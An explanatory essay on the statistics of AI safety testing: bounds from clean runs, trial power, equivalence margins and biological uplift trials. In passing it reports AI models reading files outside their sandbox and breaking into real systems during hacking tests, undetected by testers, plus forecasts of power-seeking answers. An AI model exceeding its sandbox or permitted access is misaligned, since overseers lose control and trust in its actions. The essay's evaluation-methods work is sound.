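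How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Releasing the model then has no greater expected loss than delaying it only if a run of zero failures is at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower). If the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe model would fail once in 100, 9,204 when it would fail once in 1,000, and 92,097 when it would fail once in 10,000. These numbers roughly halve if the safe model never fails.

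If failures are rare enough, the test requires more prompts than any developer can run. For a developer limited to 100,000 independent prompts, even a run with zero failures cannot halve the odds of a fault if its failure rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such failures developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and how realistic it is depends on the test. A developer can ask its own model far more than 100,000 short questions and score the answers with a program. But the hacking runs in which Claude models broke into real systems took at least 10 hours each, so 100,000 of them would take at least a million hours. Better attacks can also change the limit, because a procedure that breaks most faulty models and few sound ones needs far fewer repetitions.

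### Limiting one rate or comparing two

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes many more trials than showing that its failure rate is below some limit. If the limit is 1 percent, 299 prompts without a failure are enough. But Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts each, that chance is only 22.6 percent. The older model would fail about five times on average and the newer one two or three times, so luck can easily produce or hide the difference.

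Kaur calculated the power of eight public test sets in this way, and the results ranged from 14.9 percent for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3 percent for one with 2,100. The calculations assume failure rates and take only the size of each set into account. One of the eight sets measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so the figures can't be used to tell which set is best. They show that a set can be too small to rank two models and still large enough to rule out a 1 percent failure rate in either.

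Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use a statistical test to judge the claim that a model lacks an ability, with the burden of proof on the developer. They count each success at the dangerous task as a safety failure. They start by assuming that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold, and reject this assumption only if successes are rare enough. They applied the method to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that an ability was absent were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

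Requiring zero failures can also reject a model that meets the target. A run of 2,995 trials without a failure establishes a rate below one in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, but a model whose true rate is one in 2,000 will complete such a run only 22 percent of the time. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. The tester has to choose that larger test in advance, because extending a test only after seeing a failure gives a bad model a second chance to pass and raises the error rate above 5 percent.

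Testing for several abilities creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests for ten abilities and declares each one absent if its run is clean. If all ten rates were exactly at their thresholds, each ability would have a 5 percent chance of a false pass, and the chance of at least one false pass would be 40 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use standard corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by ten, which changes the rule of three to a rule of 5.3. With 520 clean trials, the upper bound on each ability's rate rises from 0.57 percent to about 1 percent.

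### Related prompts

All these figures assume independent trials, but the people who write benchmarks often start from a few templates and reword them. A model that handles one version will tend to handle the others, so ten versions of a prompt provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1 percent. If all ten versions in a family always gave the same result, the benchmark would be equivalent to 52 trials, and the bound would be 5.6 percent. Kaur cautions that dividing by the design effect is only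 an approximation, and recommends that developers calculate any bound they publish with a model that represents the correlation directly.

Related prompts make a false pass more likely because their failures cluster together. A benchmark might include none of the few families of prompts on which the model fails, even if the average failure rate is fairly high. Anthropic's standard audit runs about two sessions per scenario, so finding no failures for some behaviour could be equivalent to between 1,150 and 2,300 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be between 0.13 and 0.26 percent.

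Published results can leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which gave the model 328 harmful prompts and found problems with four of them. From these counts, we can estimate the share of prompts that cause problems, with a 95 percent range of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report the share of responses that were harmful, which matters most to users because they receive responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful.

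Red teaming raises the same question in a more extreme form. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each a reaction to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. If that trial finds no failures, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate, which is almost no information. Counting each message as a separate trial would give a bound of 3 percent.

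### What we knew before the test

The upper bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses a *prior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. One family of priors has the same effect as adding imaginary trials with no failures. If earlier evidence counts as 2,000 such trials, 520 real ones bring the total to 2,520, and the bound falls from 0.57 to 0.12 percent.

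It is hard to judge how much weight the earlier evidence deserves. A new model may resemble its predecessor closely enough for the old results to count, but people may also give it different work. The comparison between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 was falsely reassuring because the two models were given different work. If a developer counts 2,000 trials of an older model as evidence about a new one, its conclusion rests mostly on the assumption that the two fail at similar rates.

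A prior also changes how many trials a developer needs. If a model either never fails or fails once in 1,000 uses, and the two are equally likely at the start, the developer needs about 2,940 clean trials to lower the chance of a fault to 5 percent, compared with about 750 if that chance starts at 10 percent.

The estimate depends on the prior even when analysts claim to know nothing, because there are several ways to express ignorance. After 520 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of one failure in 522 uses, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about one in 1,042. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use whatever relevant information they have and be "candid" rather than "conservative". It warns that cautious 95 percent bounds can lead to poor decisions later.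 For example, a company that ranks risks by their upper bounds will put the risk it has tested least at the top, even if it has good reasons to think that risk is small.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers faced these limits long before anyone tested language models. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

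They asked what an observer with no useful prior knowledge should conclude after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their version of ignorance, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without a failure has even odds of running for as long again without one. To have even odds of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure. If we count prompts instead of hours, a system with no failures in 520 prompts has even odds of failing at least once in the next 520, and will almost certainly fail at least once in the next million.

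That last figure is too pessimistic for anyone who thinks the system might be perfect, because this prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. But Littlewood and Strigini found that observers can reach strong conclusions only if they hold strong beliefs before testing. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure. The observer must essentially believe this before the test begins. A good record with similar products doesn't help much either. Starting from ignorance, ten successes in ten projects give an 11 in 12 chance that the next one succeeds, which leaves an 8 percent chance that it fails.

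Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the first failure would take 10 billion hours of testing on average, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

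Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because testing exposes the most frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a military-style command and control program, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so clean trials from before the repair are weaker evidence afterwards. A developer that retrains a model between tests has the same difficulty.

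Copies of an AI model are much cheaper to run than copies of an aircraft's control system, so some of these numbers look less daunting today. Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but they reply that the doubt then shifts to whether the test environment and the program that scores the results can be trusted. Anthropic's hacking tests had both problems, because the environment was accidentally connected to the internet and break-ins went unnoticed. More runs under the same conditions would not have corrected either problem.

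American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same distance, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

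Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so around 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to establish an injury rate as low as that of human drivers. The engineer Peter Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the driving study mentioned neither of the two aerospace papers, which had appeared more than two decades earlier, but the omission doesn't affect the arithmetic.

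Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that such calculations ignore what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a limited prior belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the design meets a certain goal, and fills in the rest of the prior in the least favourable way. The assessor still has to justify that limited belief. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), finds that the method makes road testing a feasible basis for safety claims only for certain ranges of required reliability and prior belief.

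Driverless cars have since covered nearly the distance that seemed impossible before release. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The cars did have some crashes with injuries, so this was not a run of zero failures, but those crashes were common enough to count and compare. Most of the miles came from carrying passengers, so the company could not have used this evidence to decide whether to start carrying them.

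### Getting more from each trial

Testers can reduce the number of trials in several ways, each of which relies on an extra assumption or on information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out.

A *sequential test* lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester names two failure rates, one acceptable and one not, and updates the likelihood ratio between them after every trial. Each clean trial moves the ratio slightly towards the acceptable rate, and each failure moves it much further the other way. The test ends when the ratio crosses one of two limits set in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test and needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the model lacks the ability.

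Sequential tests need fewer trials than larger fixed tests that allow for a few failures, but they cannot beat the rule of three. Suppose a procedure accepts a model after 1,000 clean trials in a row. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of such a run, so the procedure will accept it at least that often. To keep the chance of accepting it below 5 percent, any procedure must require at least 2,995 clean trials, whatever its rule for stopping.

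Testers can also look where failures are most likely. Suppose a developer knows that a certain failure happens only when a model meets a security barrier, which occurs in 1 percent of uses. If 3,000 trials drawn at random from all uses show no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is one in 1,000. If all 3,000 are drawn from the risky 1 percent and show no failures, the bound is one in 1,000 for those uses and one in 100,000 overall. This holds only if the 1 percent figure is accurate and the failure does not occur in the other 99 percent of uses. Anthropic's auditors could not have used this method to find the behaviour behind the four break-ins, because they had not thought of the situation that produced it.

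Ordinary red teaming also concentrates on prompts likely to cause failures, but testers don't track how common those prompts are in real use. The results can therefore show that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

#### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal every time a tester tries it may still have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. For a specific answer, a researcher can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

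The worst prompt in a larger collection is usually more dangerous, and the method predicts how much more. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of the number of prompts. It then extends the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful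 answers.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been very far off. The largest errors involved tiny probabilities. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

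In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75 percent of the time. They also forecast how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but these were multiple-choice questions and the model took no real actions.

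This is good evidence that near misses contain information that a count of zero omits. It is weaker evidence about real use, because the prompts in the test and in the simulated deployment came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt and users find new things to do with a model. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular model may receive billions. For an agent that works for many hours, a tester would have to repeat the whole run many times to estimate a single elicitation probability.

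*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to reach the rare cases in steps. The tester starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, and generates similar prompts that produce behaviour at least as bad. The tester repeats this until the behaviour reaches the chosen severity. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000 (0.1⁴). The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, and it works without access to the model's internals.

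Eshra and colleagues measured extremely long answers and endless repetition, two costly but fairly mundane faults. Both vary in degree, so the search can progress from mild cases to severe ones. A model that deletes a customer's files may show no milder version of the behaviour first, and the search would have nothing to guide it. The prompts were also artificial, since the method assembles them from a second model's vocabulary by a mathematical rule. The researchers found that the estimates varied a great deal with the choice of second model, and they present the estimates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as forecasts of how often users will see the faults.

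## Does "no significant difference" show that a model adds no danger?

A person who wants to build a weapon already has search engines and textbooks, so the rate at which a model gives harmful answers doesn't measure how much those answers would help. To measure the difference a model makes, researchers run human trials, also called *uplift* trials, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model. A difference that "fails to reach significance" is easy to misread as evidence that the model adds no danger, because a small enough trial will usually produce that result even if the model helps a great deal.

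### An invented trial

Suppose 4 of 75 people succeed without a model and 5 of 75 succeed with it. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large in the model group's favour if the model had no effect. In that case, luck alone would divide the nine successes between the groups, and one group would always get at least five. Half the time that would be the model group, so the p-value is 0.5. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is far from significant.

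The calculation of a p-value assumes that the model has no effect, so the result can't measure how likely that is. A p-value of 0.5, for example, does not mean there is a 50 percent chance that the model is harmless.

A *confidence interval* is more useful because it gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The success rates here are 5.3 and 6.7 percent, a difference of 1.3 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −6 to +9 points. An effect at the upper end would more than double the success rate, from 5.3 percent to about 14 percent. The trial's finding of no significant difference is therefore compatible with both no effect and a large one.

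### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Researchers can calculate before a trial how large an effect must be for them to have a good chance, usually 80 percent, of detecting it. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, 5.3 percent of those without the model succeed, and the researchers use the usual two-sided test, which looks for differences in either direction. To give them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the model would have to raise the success rate to about 21 percent, nearly four times as high. If the model only doubled the rate, the trial would have about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

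A stricter significance threshold makes this worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That threshold is sensible for a claim that AI makes programmers faster. But in the invented trial, it would raise the smallest detectable success rate from about 21 to about 27 percent, so models that add more danger would pass.

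After a non-significant result, people sometimes calculate the trial's power by assuming the true difference equals the observed one. For the invented trial, this gives about 6 percent. The statisticians John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey explained in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this figure adds no information, because it is the p-value converted to another scale. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an after-the-fact power of about 50 percent, and higher p-values correspond to lower power.

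Among non-significant results, those with the highest after-the-fact power have the lowest p-values, so they contain the most evidence that there *is* an effect. Fairly high after-the-fact power can therefore also mislead people into seeing good evidence of no effect. Calculating power after a trial is still legitimate for an effect, such as a doubling, that was chosen on other grounds.

### Setting a margin of tolerable harm

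*Equivalence tests* reverse the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest effect they are willing to tolerate. They then assume that the true effect is outside the margin unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A full equivalence test does this in both directions, but testing only for danger requires just the upper half. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority test* because they use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. A model passes if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the increase in success is below the margin.

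In the invented trial, that upper bound is 7.7 percentage points. It is lower than the +9 above because a one-sided bound puts the whole 5 percent chance of error on one side. The table shows the conclusion for several margins, and how many people a new trial would need if the model truly had no effect and 5.3 percent of each group succeeded.

| Largest tolerable increase | Does the invented trial pass? | People per group for an 80% chance of passing | People per group for a 95% chance |
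|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Yes | about 60 | about 110 |
| 5 points | No | about 250 | about 440 |
| 2 points | No | about 1,600 | about 2,700 |
| 1 point | No | about 6,200 | about 10,900 |

The margin must be set before the developer sees the data, because a developer who picks it afterward can always pass. A model can also pass this test and still have a statistically significant effect. If 5.0 percent of 10,000 people succeed without a model and 5.7 percent of another 10,000 succeed with it, the difference is statistically significant, but the interval runs only from about 0.1 to 1.3 points.

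*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests in place of claims of "no significant difference", and trials with 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that would worry anyone. Its example is a fivefold increase. If 5 percent of novices already succeed without help, that would raise their success rate to 25 percent, which is a lot to tolerate.

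A forecasting survey suggests what a fivefold increase might mean. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. They asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when respondents imagined a laboratory trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. If every such outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would mean 400 more expected deaths that year. The respondents were guessing, and they were reacting to a sign of general AI progress, so we can't attribute all 400 to the release of one model. Still, an estimate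 like this lets people argue about whether a margin is too wide.

The margin is a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, so statisticians can't derive it from the data. A developer that wants to release its model has an interest in a wide margin, so a regulator or another public body should set the margin. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes review study designs and keep confidential records of them before anyone collects data. Those records could include the margin.

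### Two trials from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an early trial by the think tank RAND. Fifteen teams had up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from 2023. Experts then scored the plans' viability on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. Scores were 0.12 points higher with one model and 0.56 points lower with the other.

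RAND concluded that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which leaves open a change too small for the trial to detect. If the p-value is two-sided, these figures imply a 95 percent interval of very roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. An average gain of a full point is therefore unlikely, but half a point is quite possible. The average may also be a poor guide to how much the models help the most skilled users. One team that specialised in getting around models' safeguards produced the highest-scoring plan in the study, though a single team could have been lucky.

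OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' written answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

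People have read OpenAI's study in opposite ways. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, while DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) treated the study as a possible reason for caution. Whether the result is significant depends largely on the correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI measured five aspects of performance on five tasks in two groups of people, and correcting for all 50 combinations with the Bonferroni method would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

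The Bonferroni correction reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting a test's starting assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that a model has a dangerous ability, so the correction makes it harder to declare the model safe. It made danger harder to find in OpenAI's test, which started by assuming that GPT-4 gave no help. OpenAI noted that standard methods mostly guard against false positives, although false negatives may do far more harm when a model is dangerous.

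"No effect" was the worse of the two readings, because most of the measured changes were improvements and the trial was too small to detect anything except very large effects. Singling out total accuracy after seeing the results, though, would have unfairly favored finding an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting p-values with and without the correction, along with effect sizes and intervals, which would have made this dispute easier to settle.

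### Novices in a real laboratory

Both of these trials tested written work. The few trials of hands-on laboratory work before 2026, such as a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were tiny or short. With five people in each group, even four successes in one group against one in the other would not be statistically significant.

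*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In it, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. All had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 participants with models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent; p = 0.759).

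The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have done anything from cutting success by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half. The trial would have passed with a fivefold margin, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' example, because a fivefold increase is well outside the interval. It would have failed with a twofold margin, because a doubling is inside it. Active Site set no margin because it designed the trial to detect a benefit, not to rule one out.

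If we compare each hypothesis at the base rate that fits it best, the result is about 2.6 times as probable if the models had no effect as if they doubled the success rate, and almost 40 times as probable as if they multiplied it by five. These likelihood ratios are weak evidence against a doubling and strong evidence against a fivefold increase.

The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, which would have given 90 percent power. Using the lower rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that they had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. These calculations are legitimate because the researchers chose the effect sizes themselves instead of using the observed difference.

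The other measurements point towards a modest benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A statistical analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added after the trial, estimates that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 percent chance of some benefit. On one task, the participants who attended nearly every session succeeded 80 percent of the time with models and 63 percent without. That difference was significant, but the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for this. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sums up the main result fairly when it says that the intervals are wide, that there probably wasn't a large effect, and that a more exact answer would take a larger sample.

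The trial still changed some minds. The median respondent in Parry and colleagues' survey had expected 27 percent of the group with models to succeed. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A trial that rules out a large benefit in laboratory work therefore does not rule out a large benefit in planning.

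### Later trials

Amazon's trial of an unreleased model is much larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored them. One group wrote plans with the model, another wrote them without it, and a third wrote them without it and revised them with the model on a second day. Amazon counted an increase in scores as "material" only if, for both new and revised plans, it was significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10 percent of the scale.

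Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and reports that the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a follow-up test. The radiological result shows that the trial could detect a problem, so its clean result for biology is more reassuring than one from a procedure that has never flagged anything.

But Amazon's trial passes a model unless the data prove an increase above 10 percent of the scale, whereas a non-inferiority test passes it only if the data rule out an increase above the margin. If the true increase on some measure were exactly 10 percent, the observed increase would fall below that about half the time, even in an enormous trial, and the model would pass on that measure. Requiring the same result for new and revised plans makes missing a real increase even more likely. We would need the upper bounds on the differences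 to say how large an increase the biology result rules out, and "no material uplift" does not provide them.

A trial's conclusion also depends on what the comparison group uses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, gives novices more help with planning than an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection states that the study is not statistically significant and used it as one input to its risk assessment. Comparing a new model with one that people can already get is a reasonable way to measure what the release adds. But if every developer does this, small increases can accumulate without any trial detecting them. If five successive models each raised the success rate by 20 percent, the final rate would be about 2.5 times the original.

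### How fast a trial ages

Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that four frontier models launched while it was under way. Participants could use some of them, but Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only four days before the end.

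How much this matters depends on why the models didn't help more. If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, improving the written advice might change little, and the result could hold for years. If they failed because the advice was wrong, the result might not hold for the next model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) looked for the answer in the participants' conversations and notebooks. It focused on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group appeared to have got this step right, and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success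 rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures, and handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that the trial's results are out of date, but it does not show how much better novices would do today. The forecasters had expected slower change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of novices with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, but these trials are at an early stage.

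Running a new trial for every model would be too slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti proposes trials about twice a year, with cheaper question sets for the models released in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would also use the results of past trials to learn how scores on such question sets relate to uplift, so that developers could predict a new model's uplift from its scores. Fitting that relationship would take many comparable trials, but the existing ones differ in their tasks, participants and measures.

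Righetti's schedule also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The company cannot do that once people have downloaded the model and can run it themselves, so releasing a model for download needs stronger evidence beforehand.

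## Would the test have caught the problem if it were there?

Amazon's trial flagged the model's radiological plans, which showed that the trial could detect a problem. Few tests come with such evidence, so testers who want it have to produce it themselves. They run their usual procedure on a model known to have the problem, called a *positive control*, and count how often they find the problem. Medical laboratories do the same when they add a sample known to contain a virus to a batch of patients' samples. If that sample tests negative, the laboratory can't trust the other negative results.

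A developer that skips this step has to guess its test's sensitivity. In the table of a thousand models, a pass cut the risk by more than half or hardly changed it, depending on that sensitivity.

### Graders that miss failures

The rule of three assumes that the grader, meaning the person or program that scores the model's answers, recognises every failure. Suppose it recognises only a share *s* of them. A model with failure rate p then produces a recorded failure in a share ps of trials, so a clean run limits ps instead of p. Dividing by s gives

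upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/(ns)

When a grader finds no failures in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 percent if the grader catches every failure, 1.1 percent if it catches half, and 11 percent if it catches one in twenty.

Testers can measure s by giving the grader answers that people have confirmed as failures. If it catches 18 out of 20, the best estimate of s is 90 percent, but the true value could be as low as 72 percent at 95 percent confidence. At 72 percent, the bound for 520 prompts rises to 0.80 percent. The confirmed failures also have to resemble the ones that matter. If a grader always misses one type of failure, s is zero for that type, and testing more prompts can't put an upper bound on how often it happens.

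Failures can go unnoticed in a tester's records. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tested Claude Fable 5.1 before its release and found that the model had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same on that test.

### Scoring a whole procedure

Even a perfect grader can only catch failures that happen during the test, and a test may never provoke the failure at all. Kaur deals with both problems by treating the prompts, the testers and the grader as one procedure and asking how often it "fires", or ends with a reported failure. Let q₁ be the chance that it fires on an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it fires on an acceptable one. These are the sensitivity and the false alarm rate under other names. After n independent clean runs,

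likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Kaur expresses the result in *bits*, where each bit of evidence from a clean run halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If a red-teaming campaign flags 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a clean campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. That is 3.17 bits, enough to lower a 10 percent chance of a fault to 1.2 percent. If unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, a tester using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 of them, with no failures, to get as much evidence.

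If a red-team campaign finds a problem in 90 percent of both bad and good models, a clean result gives no evidence about which kind a new model is. This could happen if the testers can get something objectionable out of almost any model, or if the grader counts harmless answers as harmful. With rates of 90 percent for bad models and 85 percent for good ones, five clean campaigns give 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean campaign with rates of 90 and 10 percent. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, but they show why a red team's success rate against bad models isn't enough to tell us how much evidence a clean result gives.

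A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because q₁ is the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. Someone who sent 100 prompts and set n to 100 would wrongly conclude that the odds of a fault had fallen by a factor of 9¹⁰⁰. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed and must carry nothing over from the first. Even then, two teams that learned the same methods will probably overlook the same things, so the second clean campaign is weaker evidence than the first.

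Both rates are hard to measure. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The rate for acceptable models, q₀, is even harder to measure, because someone has to know that a model is acceptable. A tester who can only put an upper limit on q₀ can use that limit in the formula, but the result will understate the evidence.

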